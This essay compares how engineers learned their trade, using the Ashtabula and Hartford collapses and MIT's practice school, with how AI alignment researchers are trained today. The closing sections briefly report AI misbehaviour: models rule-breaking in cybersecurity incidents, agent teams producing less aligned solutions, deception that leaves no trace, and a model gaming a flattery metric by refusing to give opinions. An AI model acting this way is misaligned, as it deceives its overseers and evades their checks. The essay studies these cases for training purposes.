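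In a Howe bridge, the top beams and sloping braces are squeezed, and iron rods take the pull. Stone used the same design but made all of it in iron. A timber strong enough to carry the load is usually also too thick to buckle, or bow sideways and fold. Iron is much stronger, so a builder can use thinner pieces, but thin pieces buckle easily. Stone made the top of the bridge and its braces from slender beams laid side by side without joining them.

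The legislature's engineers found that the parts in tension were very strong and the parts in compression very weak. Aldrich gives the top beams a safety factor of 1.6, so they would fail at 1.6 times the load Stone should have allowed for. Sound practice called for a factor of at least five. The engineers estimated that riveting small plates across the separate beams would have made the braces five times as safe and the top beams ten times as safe. Stone could then have left out much of the iron, so his ignorance of buckling led to needless expense as well as deaths.

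Joseph Tomlinson, who made the drawings, told Stone that the braces were too weak, and Stone dismissed him. Charles Collins, who supervised the construction, kept quiet because he thought it out of place to object once a "bridge man" was in charge. Stone's experience with wooden bridges had given him confidence and authority but no way of knowing that iron would behave differently.

Some engineers were kinder to Stone. In a paper on the collapse for the American Society of Civil Engineers, Charles Macdonald wrote that the country's iron bridge builders could almost be counted on one's fingers in 1865, and he thought Stone's experience had entitled him to try. But a 147-foot iron railway bridge that Whipple built in 1853 was still carrying trains, so Stone could have found someone to ask. Macdonald put more blame on the inspectors, because he thought any well-known bridge engineer of 1877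 would have called the bridge unsafe. The coroner's jury likewise blamed the railway for never having a competent engineer inspect the bridge in its eleven years of use.

Engineers have also questioned the physical cause of the collapse. *Collapse of Ashtabula Bridge on December 29, 1876* (1993) concludes that the bridge very likely broke at a flaw in an iron casting after fatigue, the slow growth of a crack under repeated loads. Fatigue was largely unknown at the time, and only one of the original investigators noticed the flawed casting. If so, a well-schooled designer's bridge might also have collapsed, though he would probably not have made the braces so weak.

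### The Hartford roof

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut was a flat steel frame 91 metres by 110, held 25 metres above the arena floor by four legs. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) explains that the roof's engineers chose an unusual layout to save money and checked it with the most advanced computer analysis of the day. The roof fell under heavy snow at 4:19 a.m. on 18 January 1978, a few hours after 5,000 people had left a basketball game. It was carrying 66 to 73 pounds per square foot, about half the load it should have been able to bear.

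The engineers had several chances to find the mistake. While the frame was still on the ground, inspectors told them that some of the joints had sunk too far. After workers lifted it into place, it sagged twice as much as the computer had predicted, and the engineers said that such differences were to be expected. A subcontractor then found that his brackets would not fit the distorted frame. The project manager told him to deal with it or be responsible for the delay, so he altered the brackets. The year after the roof was finished, a member of the public reported that it was sagging, and the engineers assured the city that it was safe.

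The bars in the top layer were squeezed, like the braces at Ashtabula. The load P at which a long, slender bar buckles is

P = π² × E × I ÷ L²

E is the stiffness of the steel, and L is the length between the points where the bar is held straight. I measures how far the steel lies from the middle of the bar. The designers had specified a brace at the midpoint of each 30-foot bar, but the outer bars had no effective brace there. L was therefore 30 feet instead of 15, which cut the buckling load to a quarter.

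The designers had also made each bar from four L-shaped pieces set back to back, so that its end looked like a cross. Martin and Delatte suggest that students compare this with the same four pieces arranged as a square tube. For the five-inch pieces they propose, I is about three and a half times as large in the tube because more of the steel lies far from the middle. The tube would therefore carry about three and a half times the load before buckling, for the same weight of steel.

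A student can do both calculations in a strength of materials course, so the mistake was within the subject that engineering science teaches best. The engineers had left the secondary braces out of their computer model and applied the roof's weight only at the main joints. Lev Zetlin Associates, the firm that investigated for the city, thought the engineers would have found the danger with a fuller model. The sagging frame was the best clue that their model was wrong.

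Hoke (2020), general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, argues that the designers relied on the program without understanding it well enough to know whether it suited the job. Martin and Delatte cite the engineer Henry Petroski, who wanted designers to check by hand whether a computer's results made sense. The ironworkers may have understood the danger better. A newspaper reported after the collapse that they had seen the frame distort and vowed never to enter the finished building, though people often remember such warnings more clearly in hindsight.

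Bad organisation may explain the collapse as much as bad judgement does. The builders divided the work into five subcontracts under a construction manager, who refused to pay for a structural engineer on site and said he would inspect the work himself. After the collapse he said he had been responsible only for making sure the builders followed the design. The city usually required other engineers to review a project of this size but did not require it here. An outside reviewer would probably have caught the error even if the designers had never set foot on a building site.

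The investigators did not agree on the physical cause either. A second firm, Loomis and Loomis, thought the bars had first buckled by twisting. A consultant working for the architect's insurers blamed a bad weld that held up the scoreboard, but none of the other investigators accepted this explanation.

### What the collapses prove about education

According to the most widely held explanations, both structures failed because parts under compression buckled. At Ashtabula, Stone did not know the theory of buckling. At Hartford, the designers could have used it but did not apply it to the frame as built. In both cases, people who saw trouble could not stop the work. Better teaching might have helped Stone or the Hartford designers listen, but it would not have given Tomlinson or the ironworkers more power.

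Two cases can't show which kind of education is safer. Griggs does not say how Tomlinson learned engineering, and Martin and Delatte do not say where the Hartford designers studied. Tomlinson may have learned his trade at work, and the designers may have spent hours in a college machine shop. Engineers also study these two structures because they fell, while thousands of bridges built by rule of thumb and a great many roofs designed by computer stayed up.

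By Aldrich's figures, most failures of nineteenth-century American railway bridges had causes other than a bridge too weak for its train. He puts more of the blame on railways that chose cheap designs and managed their bridges badly. In 1888 and 1889 wooden bridges failed about six times as often as iron ones, but railways kept building them because they were cheap, and better engineering schools could have done little about that.

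The collapses are more useful as counterexamples to the idea that either kind of training is enough. Stone's feel for bridges did not carry over from wood to iron, so a college that taught only by putting students beside experienced men would leave them unprepared whenever the materials changed. The Hartford designers had done their calculations but were not suspicious when the frame sagged twice as far as it should have, so a college can't assume that graduates who know the theory will notice when a structure doesn't behave as the theory predicts.

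Colleges can teach some of that suspicion in ordinary classes. A teacher could give students the predicted and measured sag of a roof and ask what they would do next. In a 1987 survey by the civil engineers' society, 63 per cent of schools said they would consider a course on failures if they had suitable materials. Martin and Delatte wrote their account partly to supply such materials, and suggested using the cases in existing courses because the curriculum was already full. But students in a classroom know that the teacher chose the case because something went wrong. On a building site they would have to notice the problem themselves, and it would help to have someone experienced beside them.

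### MIT's practice school

William Walker of MIT wanted his chemical engineering students to see how chemistry changes at the scale of a factory. He took them on week-long tours of plants until there were too many students to transport. His friend Arthur D. Little had left MIT without a degree and learned the business in a small Rhode Island paper mill, where he perfected the pulping process almost single-handedly. Mattill's *M.I.T.'s School of Chemical Engineering Practice* describes the school the two men created, which opened in 1916 and still runs.

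MIT set up "stations" inside working plants, with two of its own teachers resident at each. Master's students spent six weeks at a station. They drew a diagram of the whole process, measured what happened when they changed part of it, and took turns leading a small team. Every student had to take readings for 16 to 24 hours on at least one job. One member of the first class wrote that it was one thing to give the height of an acid tower "but to climb it is another". In 1949 one team started work at eight in the morning and was still going in the small hours, when it blew the mercury from its pressure gauge into a steam line. The team gave up, close to tears, and finished the job the next day.

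Students now begin with courses in subjects such as thermodynamics and reactor engineering. According to MIT's *The Practice School Experience*, a class of six to ten then normally spends two months at each of two plants, where teams of two or three work on month-long projects. The students are enrolled in a course, and the host company does not employ them. An MIT station director guides their work and grades their technical ability, communication, leadership and professionalism.

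This arrangement makes it harder for a firm to use learners as cheap labour, the main weakness of both apprenticeship and cooperative courses. The station director works for the college and is in the plant every day, so he can see whether a student is learning. While the pump is still running, he can also ask the student why a reading looks wrong.

Former students praise the school. Robert Blumberg, in MIT's *In Practice* (2016), a centenary collection of their memories, said he learned what it means to report to somebody and how to deal with people who had no interest in his project. He also remembered a team discovering that the factory made a chemical as one product while throwing away the same chemical as waste from another. Pete Bixler was less satisfied with his first station, the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee. He had wanted hands-on work in a plant but spent most of his time at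 Oak Ridge on equations and computer code.

People who write for a centenary book are likely to be fond of the school, which had already chosen them carefully as students. Nobody seems to have compared them with similar classmates who stayed on campus. The companies' figures are only slightly better evidence. Student projects at American Cyanamid's plant in New Jersey reportedly saved the firm an average of $160,000 a year between 1962 and 1967, but the firm later closed its station because costs had risen too high. Either the savings had shrunk, or the firm thought it could get them more cheaply another way.

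The school is expensive mainly because it needs so many teachers. It had the lowest ratio of students to teachers at MIT, and in the early 1990s it cost about $1.3 million a year for 30 to 40 students, or roughly $37,000 each. This figure overstates the cost of teaching because it includes grants for students while they were on campus. Host companies paid about a quarter, and the rest came in roughly equal parts from an endowment, other industrial grants and MIT itself. To keep good station directors, the school had to raise their pay to match what industry paid people with similar experience.

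It almost closed in the late 1970s. Engineering science was in fashion, and many students thought plant work irrelevant. Students who went away for a term were also poor candidates for the research and teaching jobs that supported other graduate students. Companies disliked paying to train foreign students, who might take American methods home to competitors. The choice of students therefore depended partly on the hosts, much as masters had once chosen their apprentices. Few women attended early on, and the second was at Oak Ridge in 1973.

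Former students, many of whom ran chemical companies by then, saved the school by raising money for fellowships and later, in 1990, completing an $8 million endowment. This reliance on alumni probably explains much of why so few colleges have copied it, since a new practice school would have to pay its teachers for decades before it had any rich graduates. Professors also have little reason to spend a year in a distant factory when universities promote them for research, and most colleges have no group of large plants willing to let students see their processes.

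A large public university would find it hard to run stations like MIT's. The University of Georgia has about 450 capstone students. To send them through stations in groups of eight, it would need about 19 plants, even with three terms a year. With two resident teachers at each plant, as MIT had, it would need 38 teachers, compared with about three for weekly meetings with its capstone teams.

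## What this suggests for training alignment researchers

MIT's practice school stayed small because each group of students needed its own teachers on site. Alignment research, a much younger field, now has the same difficulty. Its aim is to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. One researcher might try to stop a chatbot from deceiving its users, while another examines the chatbot's internal calculations to find out how it reached an answer.

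Most newcomers enter the field through fellowships, which pay them to do research for a few months under someone experienced. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. She found that many programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, and that the field is still short of senior people to teach those who get in.

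### How people enter the field

MATS, a non-profit in Berkeley and London, pairs its fellows with researchers from AI companies and independent institutes. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, a fellow can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor. A research manager also meets most fellows weekly to help them plan and to help when projects get stuck. The main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows can then apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months, and more than 80 per cent of those who apply are accepted, according to *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* (2026).

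Applications to MATS rose from 878 for its seventh cohort to 2,210 for its tenth, in summer 2026 (MATS, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*). MATS offered places to about 120 of the summer 2026 applicants, or one in 18, and promised those fellows 100 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2026*).

In December 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, launched its own fellowship, planned as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. The fellowship now lasts four months, and Anthropic says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025.

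ARENA runs a taught course in London. *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report* (Scriven, 2026) describes the group that took it in May and June 2026. ARENA received 571 applications, and 26 people finished the course. Over five weeks, the first optional, they built a small language model from scratch, trained software by reinforcement learning (rewarding it when it does well), and wrote tests of how models behave. They worked in pairs with teaching assistants on call, and spent the last week on their own projects.

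Twelve of those 26 already had a doctorate or were working towards one, in subjects that included neuroscience and particle physics. They had learned to do research through their doctoral work and learned the tools at ARENA. Other people learn inside the AI companies. The engineers who build safety methods into a company's products usually worked there already, because nobody outside has the systems to practise on. Anthropic told applicants for its 2026 cohorts that even its fellows mostly use openly available models and other outside tools.

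Each route has a rough counterpart in engineering:

| Route | Usual length | Main teacher | Nearest engineering model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks | a mentor, with a research manager | MIT's practice school |
| Anthropic's fellowship | 4 months | a researcher at the company | apprenticeship in a machine shop |
| ARENA | 5 weeks | teaching assistants | college workshops with practice pieces |
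| Doctorate | 4 to 6 years | a professor | engineering science, then apprenticeship |
| Job at an AI company | no fixed end | senior colleagues | learning on the job |

Like MIT's station director, a MATS research manager follows the learner's progress on behalf of someone other than the employer. Anthropic's programme is closer to the old shop, since the company chooses the learners, suggests their work and hires many of them after watching them do it. ARENA's exercises resemble Victor Della Vos's, which taught one operation at a time and produced nothing for a customer.

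### What the programmes know about their results

The programmes publish encouraging figures. MATS reports that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 work on AI safety or security. Anthropic reports that it hired over 35 per cent of its past fellows and that over 65 per cent published work from the fellowship. At ARENA, six of the 26 people had accepted full-time jobs in the field by the end of the course, but all six had done so before it started.

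Thomas-Walters (2026), a specialist in evaluation, audited 17 such programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. She pointed out that 30 per cent of MATS alumni say they would have come without a stipend, and people that keen might well have entered the field anyway. In the 1900s, Herman Schneider's comparison of Lehigh graduates had the same flaw.

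She also asked whether the employer would have found someone equally good anyway. If so, a fellowship that places its graduate in the job changes who does the work but doesn't add a researcher. None of the 17 had published anything on this.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, replied in the discussion of the audit that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into the field quickly, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. He cited an earlier survey in which 10 per cent of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months. That aim is reasonable, but the evidence that MATS achieves it still rests on what former fellows think would have happened without the programme.

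When MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 32 credited the program with better research or technical skill, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional contacts and 21 with a mentor's reference. The write-up concludes that contacts and credentials matter more than skill. Skill was the most common single answer, though the other three together were chosen more than twice as often. The survey was voluntary, and the alumni who replied were probably more successful than those who didn't.

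Thomas-Walters suggests a better test that needs no lottery. Programmes score their applicants, and people just above and just below the cut-off are probably much alike, so researchers could compare what the two groups are doing eighteen months later. If 60 per cent of those who just got in were working on AI safety, against 45 per cent of those who just missed, researchers would need about 170 people on each side to have a good chance of detecting the gap, so several programmes would have to pool their records. Some of those who just missed would have joined other fellowships, so the gap would understate the effect of a fellowship compared with none. It would also be easier to count who has a job in the field than to measure who does good research.

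Shop owners used to say that only real work reveals ability, and MATS has some evidence for this. MATS (2026) compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three successive cohorts, the whole application explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings. A standard coding test predicted who got in but not who did well afterwards. The test may still be useful, because the weakest coders never became fellows and so were never rated. The ratings may also reflect a general impression, because mentors who scored a fellow highly on one quality tended to do so on all.

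### Mentors, courses or projects first

Programmes disagree about where a beginner should start, partly because they are trying to teach research taste, the judgement of which questions are worth pursuing and which results to trust. MATS tests applicants for it.

The best argument for starting with a mentor is that taste develops slowly without one. A researcher who picks a poor question may need six months to find out, so in ten years he would learn from about 20 choices. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, offers a shortcut in *Research Taste Exercises*. The learner writes down research ideas, asks a mentor to score them, and discusses the scores that surprised him. In an hour he can get an opinion on every idea in the list. But the mentor's opinion may be no better founded than the preference for diamond-pointed cutting tools in Frederick Taylor's shop.

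John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a good case for study in *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (2020). He writes that a research paper usually contains one main idea and too little background for a newcomer, while a good textbook presents decades of ideas in a sensible order and consistent notation. Study also saves mentors' time. One teaching assistant can explain reinforcement learning to a roomful of people, and a mentor who has only an hour a week for a fellow shouldn't have to spend it on definitions.

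In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who has mentored many MATS fellows, advises spending no more than about a month on the basics. He then recommends very small projects that take a few days each, followed by longer ones. A learner who finishes ten small projects has chosen ten questions and found out within days whether each one produced anything useful. Courses rarely offer this practice because the teacher has already chosen the question.

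These positions are closer than they look, because Nanda, a mentor, expects beginners to study first, and Schulman wrote for people already doing research. They differ mainly on when a beginner knows enough to start research, and nobody has compared people who started at different times. The research on novices favours clear explanation before open problems, which supports a short course followed by small projects. A mentor helps most once the learner has work of his own for the mentor to criticise. Someone who takes ARENA and then joins MATS follows roughly that order.

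### How fast mentors can multiply

The number of masters limited how many engineers apprenticeship could train, and the number of mentors limits alignment research in the same way. As an invented example, suppose a field has 100 mentors, each takes four trainees a year, and one trainee in ten eventually becomes a mentor. If trainees could start mentoring the year after their training, the 100 mentors would train 400 people, 40 of them would become mentors, and the number of mentors would grow by 40 per cent a year.

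Now suppose trainees need longer and become mentors three years after their training. Next year's new mentors will have trained two years ago, when the field was smaller. If the field has been growing at 25 per cent a year, it had 64 mentors then. They trained 256 people, of whom about 26 will become mentors next year, taking the total from 100 to 126. Growth therefore settles at about 25 per cent a year, and over ten years 100 mentors become about 960 instead of 2,900.

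The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption (invented) | Yearly growth in mentors |
|---|---|
| Trainees mentor the following year | 40% |
| Trainees mentor after two years | 31% |
| Trainees mentor after three years | 25% |
| Three years, and a tenth of mentors leave each year | 18% |
| Three years, and only one trainee in 20 becomes a mentor | 15% |
| Three years, and each mentor takes eight trainees | 40% |

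If taking eight trainees means that each gets half the attention and only one in 20 becomes a mentor, growth falls back to 25 per cent and the field has spent twice as much on fellows. Machine shops that took boys as cheap labour made a similar mistake.

Four trainees a year per mentor is close to current practice. MATS has 1.2 fellows per mentor and is starting three cohorts between June 2026 and January 2027, so a mentor who took part in all three would have three or four fellows. At four each, the 2,000 to 2,500 people whom Żurek expected to finish in 2026 would need 500 to 625 mentors. Programmes also compete for the same mentors, so the field can't count them by adding up the number each programme advertises.

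Research managers could get round the limit by doing some of the teaching and leaving mentors to judge ideas. Żurek notes that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. Engineering colleges got round the limit by lecturing and trained far more people, but they eventually lost much of the practical teaching. A programme that replaced mentors with videos would probably lose the part of research that mentors find hardest to explain.

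### Principles that will last

The Grinter committee wanted colleges to teach principles because practice goes out of date. Scriven says AI safety techniques can become obsolete within months. ARENA has to keep rewriting its exercises, and in 2026 one student asked whether it should spend less time on interpretability (the study of models' inner workings) because the industry's priorities were changing.

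ARENA asked its students how long each week's material would have taken them to learn alone. They estimated 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning, which has a settled body of theory, and 1.3 weeks for testing language models, a much newer subject. These are guesses by people who had just enjoyed the course, and they found the testing exercises less polished. Still, the estimates fit the idea that teaching adds most where a subject has principles to teach.

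The students' complaints about the testing week support it too. Some wanted to know what makes a good test, including how to choose a baseline (the result to compare with) and how to tell a real difference from chance. Statisticians worked out much of the answer long before language models existed. Suppose a researcher changes how he trains a model and finds that it lies in 8 of 100 test conversations instead of 12. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, and he would need more than 800 conversations with each version of the model to have a good chance of confirming it. He can use the same calculation on any future model.

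A sensible list of lasting subjects for alignment would therefore include probability and statistics, the design of experiments, linear algebra, and the theory of how models learn. Other fields use most of these too, so a student could learn them in an ordinary degree and a five-week course could assume them. Mann's objection still applies, since students forget mathematics they never use. A programme could deal with that by having fellows calculate, before each experiment, how many test cases they will need.

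### What funders reward

Federal grants helped push engineering colleges towards research after 1945, and the money behind alignment training could have a similar influence. Thomas-Walters estimates that at least $70 million has been spent on such programmes, and she found that the best-funded ones tended to publish the least detail about their results. Kidd replied that AI Safety Camp, the one programme to commission and publish an outside assessment, probably did so because it was short of funds. If he is right, funders have not been demanding public evidence. He also said that Coefficient Giving, a large funder, has investigated MATS in detail without publishing the results.

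Programmes have good reason to favour work that ends in a paper, because other researchers can check it. MATS advertises more than 215 publications and 17,000 citations, and Anthropic expects its fellows to aim for a public output. But a fellow with four months will tend to choose a question he can answer in that time, and he may come to think that all good questions are that size.

Sponsors also decide which subjects people learn. Anthropic's fellowship concentrated on AI safety when it launched, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. By September 2026 applicants could also choose tracks in security, reinforcement learning, and machine-learning systems and performance, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). Work on making models run faster is useful to Anthropic whether or not it makes them safer. The company still runs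 the safety track, and a wider programme may have room for more fellows, so it is worth watching how many people choose each track.

A large funder could also improve matters quickly by requiring every programme to follow up the applicants it narrowly rejected. ECPD's minimums changed courses even at colleges that had never wanted to change. Coefficient Giving has said it is considering a project to set clearer standards for measuring outcomes. It would have to choose the measure carefully, because if it rewarded programmes for the share of alumni with jobs in the field, they would do best by accepting people who were about to get one anyway.

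### Guiding a first project

The bakery's students did well because their teacher kept questioning them and stopped them before a mistake could hurt anyone. The fellowships start in a similar way. Anthropic mentors pitch projects to their MATS fellows, who spend about a week trying the ideas before they choose. In other groups, the mentor sets the general direction and the fellow decides how to pursue it. *Applying to MATS* describes the early weeks as a time when fellows rethink their first idea and learn what good progress looks like.

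After that, the amount of guidance varies. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a small research group in Berkeley, often get two or three hours a week with their mentor and spend about a quarter of their time working with or learning from other researchers. A biosecurity mentor offers two half-hour meetings a week and warns that he will not debug code. That hour is a fortieth of a full working week, whereas Taylor worked beside skilled patternmakers all day. Messages between meetings help, but a fellow has to notice a problem before he can ask about it.

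The best use of a short meeting is probably to look at raw results before conclusions. Suppose a fellow reports that his new training method has halved the rate at which a model flatters its users. The mentor asks to see 20 of the model's answers, and they find that it now refuses to give an opinion on anything, which improves the score but makes the model useless. A fellow who sees this once will probably read the answers himself next time. Mentors can let a fellow lose an afternoon to a bug, as the bakery teacher let the rails jam, but a flaw like this one could waste the whole fellowship.

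Fellows arrive with different skills, so mentors shouldn't guide them all equally. A physicist with a doctorate may need no help designing an experiment but a lot of help with code, and a software engineer may need the opposite.

### Where the comparison fails

Engineers in 1955 disagreed about how much thermodynamics to teach, but they agreed on what it was. Alignment researchers disagree about matters nearly as basic. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and Scriven calls it the dominant alignment method. But one participant in the discussion of Thomas-Walters's audit pointed out that people in the field seriously disagree about whether it makes AI safer. A committee that tried to list six alignment sciences would mostly record its own members' opinions.

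Alignment researchers also seek knowledge, while engineers mostly build to meet a need. Someone trying to discover whether a model can hide its intentions has no client, no specification and no obvious sign that the work is finished. Doctoral training in the sciences may prepare them better than any engineering course. But some alignment work is much like engineering design under constraints, such as stopping a model from lying without making it worse at mathematics or more expensive to run.

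Engineers had a long record of failures to study, and outsiders could examine the wreckage, as they did at Ashtabula. Alignment research is only starting to build such a record. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* examines the behaviour of the company's models in recent incidents. The investigators could not find a single root cause, and they admitted that their pre-release checks had not warned them of misalignment this severe. They have since added tests, including a hacking exercise misconfigured so that the model cannot solve it without breaking the rules.

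Students could learn a lot from such cases, as Martin and Delatte wanted engineering students to learn from Hartford. But the company investigated its own product, and outsiders would find it much harder to examine the model than a broken bridge. And unlike a faulty bridge, which eventually falls, a model that deceives people successfully may leave no sign that anything went wrong.

Alignment research also moves faster than engineering did. American engineering took about a century to go from canals to engineering science, so teachers could correct their mistakes in the next generation. An alignment fellow who trains in 2026 and begins mentoring in 2029 may pass on methods that no longer work.

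### When agents do the coding

AI agents, which can write and run programs by themselves for hours, now do much of the coding in this field and some of the research. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had agents work on the open problem of training a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one, and found that they did better than human researchers.

In Anthropic's August study, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude worked on ten known faults of language models, such as deception. For each, it found a fix that improved the model's scores without making it less capable. The best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen and on models more than four times larger.

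On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, and human researchers closed 20 per cent. If a model were honest in 60 of 100 test conversations, the agents' method would raise that to 94 and the humans' to 68. Anthropic compared the agents with ideas from experienced researchers, but the agents had improved their methods through repeated testing, so part of their lead may come from the number of attempts. Anthropic also has an interest in showing what its models can do.

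Someone had already told the agents which fault to fix and how to measure it, so the task was like the homework problem with the beam, only much harder. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on a less defined task, answering the research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the results in both cases. Two cases are limited evidence, and newer agents may do better. For now, the evidence suggests that agents are strongest on the part of alignment work that most resembles engineering.

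If so, courses should spend less time on writing routine code and more on deciding what to build and whether to believe the result. Colleges faced a similar choice when computers replaced drawing boards. Eugene Ferguson thought that students who stopped drawing would lose their feel for machines. Similarly, a student who has never built a language model may be slow to notice that an agent has built one wrongly. ARENA still has students write a small one from scratch, and their average confidence in doing so rose from 6.6 to 9.2 out of 10. A week of this seems worth keeping even though an agent could do the exercise in minutes. After that, students could use agents for most of the work, which several ARENA students asked to learn.

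Students need separate practice in checking an agent's work. Hiring managers report that junior engineers often accept an agent's code without question, whereas senior engineers see that it is poorly designed. A teacher could give students an agent's complete report, with its code and data, after planting a few mistakes, such as a test question that had leaked into the training data or a comparison with a badly trained baseline. Students would have an hour to decide what they would refuse to sign off on. Some of the reports should contain no mistakes, so that students don't learn to assume there is always one to find.

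They will also have to check agents' conduct. Anthropic's researchers found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. A fellow who hands his project to a team of agents could therefore get a better score by a method he would not have approved.

Agents could make mentors' time go further. If a project that took 12 weeks now takes three, a fellow can finish four in one fellowship and find out four times whether he chose a good question. Nanda's argument for small projects then applies to much bigger ones. But the mentor would have four projects to judge instead of one, so his attention would run out sooner.

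The greater danger is to the supply of future mentors. John Jervis started on the Erie Canal by cutting down trees, which made him useful while he learned the next job. Junior researchers have been able to learn in a similar way, by running experiments for senior ones. Żurek expects the need for junior people to fall as AI improves, and employers already prefer researchers who need little supervision. If this cut the share of trainees who become mentors from one in ten to one in 20, growth in the invented example would drop from 25 to 15 per cent a year. To avoid this, laboratories would have to pay some beginners to do work that an agent could do faster. Few machine shops would pay for training once their apprentices could leave for better wages, and laboratories have little more reason to pay for it if their junior researchers can also leave.
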